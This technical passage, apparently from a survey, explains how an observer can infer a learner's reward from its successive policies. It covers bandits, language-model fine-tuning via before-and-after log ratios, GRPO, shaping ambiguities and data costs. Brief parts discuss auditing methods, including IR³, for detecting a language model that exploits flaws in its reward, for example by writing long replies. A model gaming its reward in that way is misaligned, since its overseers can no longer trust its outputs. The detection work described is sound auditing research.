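Petriconi and colleagues mainly simulated four arms with means of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, using both the normal rule and a second version of LITE. Unlike the normal rule, the second version has a proven regret bound, but its inverse is more sensitive to errors near the extremes. They used batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, and larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities. Raising the threshold improved stability and reduced coverage, as the theory predicts.

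They also applied the inversion to three learners that don't follow the LITE rule: Thompson sampling, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. With two or four arms, the error was smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. The coverage-weighted error fell over time, but the average error in relevant rounds levelled off, because few new relevant rounds occurred once the learner had settled.

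This was an easy test in several ways. The observer knew the exact choice probabilities, and Petriconi and colleagues kept only the runs in which the learner stayed close enough to the LITE rule for their theorem to apply. They also set the threshold at 0.4, so in a relevant round the learner was choosing almost evenly between two arms. Under the normal rule with σ = 1, the believed gap in such a round is at most 0.51, so the results give little evidence of how well the observer could recover larger gaps. With eight arms hardly any rounds were relevant, and Petriconi and colleagues warn that the small weighted errors there don't indicate better recovery.

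Knowing the learner's initial uncertainty mattered mostly at the start. When the observer's assumed initial variance for one arm was between a quarter and four times the true value, the errors were largest in the early rounds and then generally declined. For example, if the observer assumes an initial variance of 4 when it is really 1, it overestimates σ by a factor of two before the first pull but by less than 4% after ten pulls. Mistakes about the best arm caused the largest errors, because every comparison includes that arm.

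In one set of simulations, the observer saw only the sequence of actions from a single ordinary run, in which the learner updates after each action. The observer estimated the learner's current choice probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 actions. These estimates generally improved as the learner's policy settled, but relevant rounds also became rarer at that stage. Petriconi and colleagues offer no guarantee for this method, since the policy may change within each window.

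## A language model before and after fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then fine-tune it to give the replies they want, often with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes replies to many prompts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores are the reward, each prompt is a state, and each complete reply is an action. If the developers release the model from both before and after this stage, an observer has two of the learner's policies and can calculate the exact probability that each gives to any reply.

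### The log-ratio formula

Developers usually penalise the model for departing from its starting point. For each prompt x, the learner then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where y is a reply drawn from the current policy π, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

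r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this reward into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves the same identity. An observer who has both models can therefore calculate the reward of every reply, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. This resembles inverting a soft policy improvement, but with the starting model's log probability subtracted.

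Suppose a model has three possible replies to a request for a dinner suggestion, and the penalty weight is 0.1:

| Reply | Probability before | Probability after | 0.1 × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.069 |
| Soup | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.069 |
| Curry | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.011 |

The reward for pasta is 0.139 higher than the reward for soup. The unknown prompt term is the same for both, so it cancels.

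The unknown constant in each prompt's rewards doesn't cancel when the observer compares replies to different prompts. If fine-tuning doubles the probability of porridge as a reply to a request for breakfast, and of pasta as a reply to another prompt, the observer can't tell which reply earns more, because adding 5 to the reward of every breakfast reply would leave the tuned model unchanged.

The observer also has to know β. If β were 0.2, the same probabilities would imply a reward difference of 0.277 between pasta and soup. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that the two models alone don't determine β.

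### Why the starting model matters

After tuning, curry is still the most likely reply, although pasta has a higher reward. An observer who saw only the tuned model and assumed that all three replies started out equally likely would wrongly infer that curry has the highest reward.

The tuned model alone does not rule out any reward. For any reward r, a starting model proportional to π* · exp(−r/β) would have led to the same tuned model π*. With an entropy bonus, a learner's converged policy determines the reward up to shaping, because the bonus favours no particular action. The penalty used here favours whatever the starting model already did, so the observer also needs to know the starting model.

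Feng and colleagues provide some practical evidence from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which already scored 56.7%, to imitate the tuned small model, and its score fell to about 50%. When they instead used the small model's log ratio as a reward, the larger model's score rose to 63.1%. The log ratio separated what training had changed from the small model's other behavior and limitations.

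Using the wrong starting model adds an error of β log(π₀/π₀′) to the inferred reward, where π₀′ is the model the observer used. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the log ratio between a larger model and a starting model. The small model did better when the starting model was an earlier version of the larger model than when it was an earlier version of the small one.

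### A checkpoint taken midway

The formula holds only at the optimum. For a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, the log ratio gives the reward for which that checkpoint would be optimal. As with a soft policy improvement, some reward fits any pair of original model and checkpoint, so we can't tell from the two models alone whether training had finished.

The error in the inferred reward depends on the path the updates take. Suppose each update multiplies the old probabilities, raised to the power 1 − λ, by the optimal ones, raised to the power λ. After t updates, the log ratio is 1 − (1 − λ)^t times its final value, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. With λ = 0.1, after five updates an observer infers every reward difference at 41% of its true size, so the differences are still in the right proportion.

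Ordinary gradient ascent also distorts the proportions because it changes the probabilities of common replies faster than those of rare ones, so the log ratio can rank replies in the wrong order.

A nearly optimal checkpoint can also mislead an observer about the rewards of rare replies. By the identity above, its shortfall in the penalised objective is β times its divergence from the optimum. Suppose a reply has probability 0.005 under the optimal policy but 0.001 under the checkpoint, and the other replies are in the right proportions to one another. With β = 0.1, the shortfall is only 0.00024, but the observer underestimates the reply's reward relative to the others by about 0.16.

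In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in 13 training set-ups. The log probabilities of individual tokens (words or word fragments) changed almost linearly with the number of updates, and a straight line typically explained over 70% of the variation. If the change were exactly linear from the start, the rewards inferred from different checkpoints would differ only in scale. But a model whose log probabilities are still changing steadily hasn't reached an optimum, so even the last checkpoint might give the wrong scale.

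### When the training rule is different

Many models learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the policies GRPO settles on don't follow the log-ratio formula, partly because its penalty acts like the KL divergence with the two models swapped.

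Without dividing by the standard deviation, and with large groups, the reward is −β · π₀/π plus a prompt term. In the dinner example, curry's reward would then be 0.061 below pasta's and 0.089 above soup's. The log-ratio formula gives 0.080 and 0.059 instead, so an observer using it would wrongly conclude that curry's reward was closer to soup's than to pasta's.

The division also prevents the observer from recovering the scale of the rewards for any prompt, because multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by ten changes none of the updates. In groups of two, the better reply always gets +1 and the worse one −1, so if each reply has a fixed reward, even an observer who saw every update could learn only how the rewards rank the replies to each prompt.

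Different rewards may also have similar effects in practice. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tuned copies of a small language model on 20 different rewards with GRPO. The log ratios varied in only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. An observer with limited data might therefore distinguish fewer rewards than the formula suggests.

### Reconstructing a known reward

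*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tried to recover a known toxicity reward from a tuned model. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses replies from a language model before and after tuning to estimate a probability distribution over rewards, and treats the distribution's width as a measure of how ambiguous the reward is. But too little data would also widen the distribution.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests. The aim is to detect whether a model has learned to exploit flaws in its reward, for example by writing long replies because the scorer rates them higher. The observer can only sample replies from the two models.

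For each prompt, the observer collects one reply from the tuned model and four from the starting model. It trains a separate network to identify the tuned model's reply by scoring all five. If reply i scores R_i, the network's probability that it came from the tuned model is exp(R_i) divided by the sum of exp(R_j) over all five replies.

This works because the true probability that a reply came from the tuned model is proportional to π*/π₀. The prompt term Z(x) is the same for all five replies, so it cancels. Suppose the only candidates are pasta and soup, with ratios of 2 and 0.5. Then pasta came from the tuned model with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8. The network matches this probability if its scores differ by log 4, or 1.386. Multiplying by the penalty weight β, which is 0.1 here, gives the reward difference of 0.139. Beigi and colleagues don't multiply by β, so their network estimates the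 reward divided by β.

The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and compared each reconstructed reward with the original. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The reconstructed and original rewards ranked pairs of replies in the same order in 84% to 88% of cases. With one reward model, increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but doubling it to 100,000 did not help. Some of the remaining error might come from tuned models that had not reached the optimum, which more samples could not fix.

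They also trained a new model from the starting point on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 chose the new model's replies over the tuned model's 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A further comparison included two methods that don't build a separate reward. One trains the new model to imitate the tuned model's replies, and the other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to make those replies more likely relative to the starting model's.

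| Model | Score under the true reward | Divergence from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.15 | 0.046 |
| Imitation | 3.78 | 0.044 |
| Trained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 0.024 |
| DPO | 4.52 | 0.018 |
| Tuned model | 4.55 | 0 |

The new model achieved 94% of the tuned model's gain in reward. Beigi and colleagues also cite the small divergences as evidence that it behaves like the tuned model. But the starting model's divergence from the tuned model was only 0.046, and training on the reconstructed reward removed only about half of it. The imitator, which learned only from the tuned model's replies, achieved 68% of the gain. This suggests that the comparison with the starting model helped, although the imitator was also trained by a different method.

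Beigi and colleagues concede that many rewards can produce the same policy, and prove that their method identifies the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. They say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that "faithfully explains" the change in behaviour. Retraining can't reveal errors in the prompt constants, because these constants don't affect the optimal policy.

### Token-level rewards from supervised fine-tuning

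Developers also fine-tune models by training them to reproduce example replies, without any reward. An observer can still ask what reward would explain the examples. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. They prove that this training is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, with a temperature of 1 and no discounting. The tuned model's log probabilities then satisfy

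log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the text with the new token added. The log probability of each token is a shaped version of its reward, as it is for any converged soft-optimal policy. Over a whole reply, the V terms cancel except for the one at the prompt, so again only a prompt term remains.

Log probabilities are never positive, so a model that used them as a reward could score better by stopping early. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log probabilities of a checkpoint from halfway through the same training:

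r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

In one example, a correct calculation of overtime pay was changed to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most other tokens kept roughly the same reward.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100,000 examples and then trained them further on r̂. GPT-4o preferred the resulting models to the fine-tuned ones in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three benchmarks. Without the halfway checkpoint, the figure was 40% to 51%. A checkpoint from around the middle of training worked best. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier checkpoints are too weak to be a useful baseline and later ones are too similar to the final model.

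The theory doesn't fully explain this success. If both sets of log probabilities were shaped versions of the same reward, subtracting one from the other would leave only shaping, and r̂ would favour no policy over any other. The subtraction is useful only because the two models are optimal for different rewards. r̂ measures what the second half of training changed, which may differ from what the demonstrators valued. The experiments had no known reward to compare r̂ with, so they show that r̂ is useful for training but not that it is correct.

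### Using more than two checkpoints

As of December 2026, no published study appears to infer a single reward jointly from three or more checkpoints of a language model. Feng and colleagues come closest. They saved a small model after 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 updates, compared each version separately with the starting model, and trained a larger model on each resulting log ratio. The log ratio from 300 updates was less useful than the later ones. It may have reflected a weaker version of the same reward or a different reward, and separate comparisons don't distinguish between these explanations.

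*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) follows even more checkpoints, 35 for one task, but uses them to track how often models exploit their reward and whether their outputs mention it.

Fitting several checkpoints jointly could test the log-ratio formula. If their log ratios were not proportional to one another within each prompt, they could not all be scaled versions of one reward. More checkpoints still wouldn't let the observer compare rewards across prompts, because the prompt term affects neither the exact gradient nor GRPO's updates.

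## Which ambiguities observing improvement resolves

The constant that fine-tuning leaves undetermined for each prompt is potential shaping in its simplest form, because a prompt is a state in which the learner acts once and then stops. Shaping of some kind has escaped the observer with nearly every learner. What the earlier policies add to the converged one varies much more:

| Learner, and what the observer sees | Rewards that stay indistinguishable | Gain over the converged policy | Verdict on x |
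|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement: two successive policies | Shaping | None | 0, the same as from the converged policy |
| Gradient ascent on a tabular policy: one exact step | Shaping | Inequalities become magnitudes | 0, instead of at most 1.5 |
| Known only to improve: the order of the policies | Shaping, scaling and whatever else satisfies the inequalities | More inequalities | For example, between −1 and 1.5, instead of at most 1.5 |
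| Greedy switching: every policy | Shaping, scaling and whatever else satisfies the inequalities | An inequality for every action passed over | Between −1 and 1.5, instead of at most 1.5 |
| Vanishing regret: every action | Any reward with the same best behaviour | None guaranteed | At most 1.5 |
| Exploration with a known margin of error: every pull | A constant added to every arm | An upper limit becomes an estimate | About 0.25, instead of below 0.75 |
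| Fine-tuning: the models before and after | A constant for each prompt | No information becomes differences between replies | 0, instead of any value |

Here x is the reward for leaving B, and its true value is 0. For the exploring learner, x is instead the second arm's mean, and its true value is 0.25. The fine-tuning entry is for a hypothetical learner in the two-state world, with the same kind of penalty for departing from a known starting policy. All the entries assume unlimited data. If the observer doesn't know the temperature, learning rate, margin or penalty weight, positive scaling of the reward also remains unresolved.

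### Why exact updates cannot reveal shaping

For most of these learners, updates depend on the reward only through differences between the values of actions in the same state. Shaping raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount, f(s), whatever policy the learner is following, so it does not change those differences.

If two learners start from the same policy, one with the original reward and one with a shaped version, the differences between action values are the same for both, so both move to the same second policy. The same argument applies to every later update, so the learners produce identical sequences of policies. Even an observer who sees every update exactly cannot tell the rewards apart.

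Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, and this amount cancels when a soft policy improvement converts values to probabilities. It also cancels in a gradient step, which uses advantages and so subtracts the state's average value, and in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. A greedy learner chooses the action with the largest value in each state, and adding the same amount to every action doesn't change which one that is. Shaping still cancels if the observer knows only that each policy earns more than the last, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

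Skalse and Abate showed that the advantages of any one policy determine the reward up to shaping. After one exact soft improvement or tabular gradient step, further such updates therefore reveal nothing more about the reward.

The argument assumes that the learner responds to the true values of its current policy. Many learners keep a table of estimates that starts from arbitrary numbers, and shaping can then be visible in their policy updates. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that learners with and without shaping converge to the same policy but differ along the way. Suppose a Q-learning agent in the two-state world starts with every estimate at zero, stays in B once, and moves that estimate halfway towards the reward it receives. The estimate becomes 0.5 with the true reward of 1 and 0.75 with the shaped reward of 1.5. Under the exponential rule at temperature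 1, the agent would next stay in B with probability 0.62 in the first case and 0.68 in the second.

To use this, the observer has to know the starting table. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recounts a result of Wiewiora that shaping the reward has the same effect on such a learner as shifting its initial estimates. An agent with the true reward whose two estimates for B both started at −1 would also stay with probability 0.68, and it would match the shaped learner from then on. (REINFORCE updates that expose the immediate reward have a similar weakness when the baseline is unknown.)

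### Inequalities and magnitudes

Watching the gradient and bandit learners in the table improve gives the observer large gains because, once they converge, their behavior no longer shows how bad their rejected options are. While they are still trying those options, the observer can infer this from how fast the gradient learner abandons them or how long the bandit learner keeps testing them.

With all four rewards in the two-state world unknown, the deterministic policy leaves a region with four dimensions. One exact gradient step leaves two, the values f(A) and f(B) of the shaping function. A soft-optimal policy leaves the same two, so if the observer knows the temperature, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, the earlier policies have nothing left to remove. (If the discount factor is in doubt, a third policy may expose the mistake.)

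Observing fine-tuning also helps by revealing the starting policy, which the tuned model alone does not reveal. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extend the shaping result to learners that pay a penalty, weighted by α, for departing from a fixed starting policy. They also show that if the starting policy changes from π₀ to π₁, adding α log(π₀/π₁) to the reward leaves the learner's optimum unchanged. An observer who doesn't know the starting policy therefore can't rule out any reward.

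### Two discount factors or two environments

Shaping moves reward between a state and the states that follow it. To detect it, the observer needs to see the agent under a different discount factor or different transition dynamics.

Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal policies for the same reward can determine it up to a constant if the policies are optimal under different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Each policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of an unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives a linear equation for every state and action. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and only 2n unknown values.

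Suppose one agent in the two-state world has a discount factor of 0.5 and another has 0.9. A change to the reward escapes both policies only if it counts as shaping at both discount factors, so there must be functions f and g with

f(s) − 0.5f(s′) = g(s) − 0.9g(s′)

for all four moves. Staying in A gives 0.5f(A) = 0.1g(A), so g(A) = 5f(A), and staying in B gives g(B) = 5f(B). Moving from A to B then requires f(A) − 0.5f(B) = 5f(A) − 4.5f(B), which is true only if f(A) = f(B). All that survives is a constant.

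*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. For each action a, with transition matrices T¹ₐ and T²ₐ in the two environments, the test places I − γ₁T¹ₐ beside I − γ₂T²ₐ, then stacks these blocks for all the actions. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. The condition extends to more experts, with rank 3n − 1 for three. If only the discount factor differs, the condition simplifies to requiring that the differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank n − 1 when stacked, which means that the agent's choices must lead to sufficiently varied states.

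This condition was easy to satisfy in simple simulations. With 18 states and five actions, all 100 pairs of random environments reached the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 cells, changing the agent's probability of slipping into a random neighbouring cell from 20% to 40% was enough.

But some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the observer sees. If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather does, adding 5 to every reward on rainy days leaves the agent's behavior the same. Rolland and colleagues prove that such variables always prevent identification. Productivity is one such variable in their model of a firm's investment, where the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. They recovered the reward, including the constant, only by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities.

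An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in a new environment does not need to identify the reward fully. If observing another expert in that environment would not rule out any more rewards, every remaining reward leads to the right policy there. On a grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward, but four experts, each with a different distribution of winds, were enough to predict optimal behaviour under new distributions.

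The same approach works for agents that always take the best action, although it cannot reveal the scale. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider rewards that depend only on the state, and prove that no environment can reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward or whether it has been multiplied by a positive number. An observer who can design the environments can resolve every other ambiguity. The observer first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs. Then, for each other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there permanently and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. The odds at which the agent switches its choice show where that state's reward lies between the two extremes, and the observer can narrow down those odds by binary search.

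Few observers have so much control. When Amin and Singh let the observer only place walls in a maze, the best method they tried with a single maze still had an error above 5, where the largest reward was 10. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the layout also matters, using two grids with the same reward features, one of which leaves strictly more rewards possible than the other. A reward inferred in the more revealing grid works in both, but one inferred in the less revealing grid can fail when the agent moves to the other.

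A known deadline has much the same effect as a second discount factor. At its last step, a soft-optimal agent in the two-state world cares only about the immediate reward, so its log-odds are 0 for leaving A and 1 for staying in B. These are the reward differences between the actions within each state. One step earlier, the log-odds are 0.31 and 1.31. The extra 0.31 is half the difference between the last-step values of B and A, so it shows how the rewards in B compare with those in A. Cao and colleagues prove that a long enough deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step and the agent can reach the states in sufficiently varied ways.

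All the results about changing transitions assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it may also depend on the next state s′, shaping can remain undetected when the transitions change. Adding f(s) − γf(s′) to the reward for each transition preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, as Cao and colleagues note, citing Ng, Harada and Russell. Changing the discount factor would still reveal the shaping, because the added terms cancel at only one discount factor.

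### A learner whose environment changes midway

Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single expert who keeps adapting to a changing environment could replace several experts. A learner can replace them sooner, because it doesn't have to finish adapting. One exact soft improvement in an environment determines the reward up to shaping for that environment. One such update before the environment changes and one after therefore give the observer the same kind of equations as two converged policies, and the same rank condition applies.

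To see this in the two-state world, suppose the learner makes its first update from the uniform policy as usual. Then the environment changes, so that each action has the opposite effect one time in five, and the learner makes a second update. Compare the true reward with the shaped one, which gives −0.5 for leaving A, 1.5 for staying in B and 1 for leaving B:

| | Leaves A, first update | Stays in B, first update | Leaves A, second update | Stays in B, second update |
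|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.562 | 0.777 | 0.550 | 0.768 |
| Shaped reward | 0.562 | 0.777 | 0.496 | 0.728 |

Without the change, the second updates would also have been identical. The change means that an observer with no prior knowledge of the four rewards could find them all up to one constant. The same reasoning applies to a tabular gradient learner that takes one exact step before the change and one after it.

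The observer has to know when and how the environment changed. The learner's second update also has to use the values of its policy in the new environment, because using old estimates would make the calculation invalid. Jacq et al. and Ramponi et al. kept the environment fixed in each of their experiments, so those experiments don't show how well this would work with estimated policies.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

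Sometimes the observer can rule out shaping without any change of environment, by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose the learner in the two-state world earned 0 in A and 1 in B, whichever action it took. Shaping would have to add the same amount for both actions in A, so

f(A) − 0.5f(A) = f(A) − 0.5f(B),

and f(A) must equal f(B). Only a constant is left. A soft improvement of the uniform policy would make the log-odds of choosing B equal to 0.5 in both states. This is the discount factor times the difference between the two rewards, so the observer would infer a difference of 1.

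The learner's updates can also show that the assumption of a state-only reward is false. A state-only reward makes the log-odds of choosing B the same in both states, but in the original example they are 0.25 in A and 1.25 in B after the first update.

Jacq and colleagues say that the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant in deterministic environments, a claim they take from Fu and colleagues (2018). This holds only under a further condition. Suppose both actions in A led to B and both actions in B led to A. The environment would be deterministic, but the learner's choices would make no difference, so it would keep choosing at random. Rewards of 0 and 1 would produce the same behaviour as rewards of 100 and −7.

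The problem can arise even when choices matter. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square at every step, so it always alternates between white and black. Suppose also that we add c to the reward on every white square and subtract c/γ on every black one. Starting from white, the robot gains c and then loses γ · c/γ = c one step later, and the gains and losses keep cancelling in this way for as long as it moves. Starting from black, it loses c/γ at once and then breaks even. The robot's route doesn't affect either total, so an observer can't infer anything about c from its behaviour.

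Two states are linked if, from some state, one action can lead to the first and another action to the second, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment, the observer can identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. The white squares of the chessboard are linked only to one another. If the robot could also stay in place by walking into the edge of the board, a corner square would be linked to its neighbours and the ambiguity would disappear.

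Rolland and colleagues point out that the general condition for state-only rewards is the same as the one for two discount factors. The chessboard fails this condition, so a second discount factor would not reveal every reward there either.

### Several learners at once

When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's situation keeps changing because the others change. Caliskan and colleagues extended Jacq and colleagues' inversion to this case, using the example of cars from rival companies that share a road but have different objectives. Each agent treats the others' current policies as part of its environment and makes a soft improvement, and all the agents update simultaneously. An observer who sees one update by one agent can recover that agent's reward, averaged over the others' actions, up to shaping.

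The other agents' changing policies can also remove the shaping ambiguity if the reward may depend only on the state and the agent's own action. A change in their policies then works like a change in the transition probabilities, and the rank condition can be satisfied. But Caliskan and colleagues allow the reward to depend on everyone's actions, and they prove that shaping then leaves an agent's updates unchanged whatever the others do.

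For example, suppose the learner's actions in the two-state world go wrong one time in five because another agent pushes it. If the push cannot affect the learner's reward directly, the second update separates the true reward from the shaped one, as before. If the push can affect its reward, the observer also has to consider a reward function that gives 1.5 for staying in B undisturbed and 2 for trying to stay and being pushed out. With matching changes to the other rewards, this function would produce the same updates as the true reward.

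*DIML* (2026) finds a similar limit for agents that respond to one another's actions with the exponential rule. For each fixed choice by the other agents, their behaviour identifies the payoff differences between an agent's own actions, but not a constant added to all of those payoffs.

Caliskan and colleagues prove three error bounds. The first extends the single-learner bound, which depends on the largest error in the predicted log probabilities, to the reward averaged over the other agents' actions. The second, for rewards that depend only on the state, replaces that largest error with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to measure. However, it compares the rewards only after averaging them over the agent's own actions, and it allows any shaping. Since shaping has one free value for each state, some shaping function always makes those averages match, even if the observer's reward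 is a wild guess, so this bound guarantees nothing. The third limits the error in predicting an agent's next update when the observer's reward is nearly right.

The paper tested the method on two agents in a 3-by-3 grid, both rewarded for reaching the far corner. In one version, both were also rewarded for keeping away from each other, and in the other, one of them was rewarded for staying close. After ten updates, the inferred and true rewards had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.59. The paper calls this high, but the inferred rewards were also correlated with the wrong reward function, at 0.32 and 0.40, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the right one.

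Correlation is a poor measure here because shaping changes it. In the two-state world, the observer recovers the reward exactly, up to shaping, from the first soft improvement, yet the recovered reward has a correlation of only 0.68 with the true one. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore come from a good inference with some shaping or from a mediocre inference.

### An opponent who varies its own policy

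Many different payoffs can explain the behaviour of players at an equilibrium, much as many rewards can explain a single converged policy. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study how to estimate the set of possible payoffs from the players' actions. An observer who is also one of the players can learn more by changing its own behaviour.

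*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who gives a soft-optimal response. The leader wants to know the follower's reward so that it can choose its own policy well. The main example is a ranger who plans patrols against a poacher.

Suppose the ranger patrols the north half the time and the south half the time, and the poacher is equally likely to go to either. The poacher may be avoiding the ranger, in which case going north is worth 1 less than going south when the ranger is in the north and 1 more when the ranger is in the south, which averages to zero. Or the poacher may not care about the ranger. No amount of data from this patrol can separate the two explanations. But if the ranger moved to the north for good, a poacher who avoids the ranger would, at temperature 1, go north only 27% of the time,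 while one who doesn't care would still go north half the time.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that some games have this problem whatever fixed policy the leader uses. In those games, no method that observes the follower under a fixed leader policy can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the leader's loss will be below a certain amount, even with unlimited observations. They compare varying the leader's policy to Rolland and colleagues' use of different environments. Their algorithm picks the leader policies expected to reveal most about the follower's reward. In a simulated anti-poaching game, it roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried, including methods that could sample from a known equilibrium.

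Varying the patrol still cannot reveal everything about the poacher's reward. The poacher has no influence over where the ranger goes, so a bonus it receives whenever the ranger is in the north, like the bonus for rainy days, doesn't affect its choices under any patrol. The ranger therefore doesn't need to know about it. Unlike a learner, the poacher responds optimally to every new patrol, apart from its usual randomness, so all the extra evidence comes from the ranger's changes rather than from the poacher improving.

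## How much data each kind of observation needs

One exact gradient step and the converged policy of a soft-optimal learner each determine the reward up to shaping. But if the observer has to estimate probabilities by counting actions, the gradient step can require hundreds of times as many observed actions as the converged policy.

### Rare actions

Suppose the learner takes an action with probability p, and the observer sees n visits to the state. The observed frequency of the action has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small error in a logarithm is about the same as the relative error in the number itself, so the standard error of log p is about

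√((1 − p)/(np)).

For this error to be 0.1, n must be 100(1 − p)/p, which is 100 visits if p is 0.5 and 9,900 if p is 0.01. For a state with two actions, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)), which also grows quickly as one action becomes rare.

At temperature 0.1, the converged learner in the two-state world leaves B about once in 3.3 million visits. The low temperature helps the observer a little, because differences in action value equal the temperature times the log-odds, so an error of 0.5 in the log-odds is an error of only 0.05 in value. But that precision takes about 13 million visits to B, in which the learner leaves about four times. An observer who watched 10,000 visits and never saw it leave could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that x is below about 0.7.

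Now suppose the same learner takes small soft steps, with λ = 0.1, and the observer watches its first update from the uniform policy. The learner then leaves B on 22% of visits. The observer calculates the difference in action values as

(α/λ) · [new log-odds − (1 − λ) · old log-odds].

Here α/λ is 1. With n visits under each policy, the new log-odds contribute 5.8/n to the variance and the old log-odds contribute 3.2/n, for a total of 9/n. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 3,600 visits under each policy, instead of 13 million.

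Early policies can also visit more states. In one long run at temperature 0.1, the converged learner returns to A only about once in 3.3 million steps, while the uniform policy spends half its time there. But early policies don't always visit more states, since a robot that keeps falling over spends much of its time on the ground. Ramponi and colleagues left out the first ten updates of their simulated robots because those updates were too noisy.

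### Level and change

A full soft improvement replaces the old policy with one that depends directly on the action values, so the observer can infer those values from the new policy's action probabilities. A gradient step only adjusts the old policy, so the observer has to measure how the probabilities changed.

In state A, the first soft update from the uniform policy gives log-odds of 0.25(1 + x), which is 0.25 for the true x. To estimate this to within 10%, the observer needs a standard error of 0.025. The learner leaves A with probability 0.562, so

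n = 1/(0.562 × 0.438 × 0.025²) ≈ 6,500 visits.

A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the same log-odds by 0.0125(1 + x), or 0.0125. The observer has to estimate the log-odds before and after the step. Both policies are nearly uniform, so each estimate has a variance of about 4/n and their difference has a variance of 8/n. An error of 10% is now 0.00125, so

n = 8/0.00125² ≈ 5.1 million visits to each policy.

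The signal is 20 times smaller, which multiplies the number of visits needed by 400, and the second noisy estimate doubles that number. Halving the learning rate would quadruple the number of visits needed.

In both cases, a 10% error means an error of 0.1 in x. The table gives the number of visits the observer needs for that precision when using the choices in one state at a time. The soft learner's temperature is 1, and the observer knows the other three rewards.

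| What the observer sees | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| First soft update from the uniform policy | 6,500 | 1,000 |
| Converged soft-optimal policy | 31,000 | 800 |
| One gradient step, learning rate 1 | 51,000 per policy | 6,000 per policy |
| One gradient step, learning rate 0.1 | 5.1 million per policy | 570,000 per policy |

The figures in the first row are for an observer who knows that the learner started from the uniform policy. If the observer also had to estimate the starting policy from the same number of visits, the figures would rise by less than 3%, because the starting policy affects the soft update only through the value of later states.

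At this temperature, early policies have no general advantage over the converged one. Learning from the converged policy takes slightly less data in B, where that policy still leaves on 21% of visits. It takes more data in A, because x has little effect on whether a learner that seldom leaves B chooses to go there.

### Policies several steps apart

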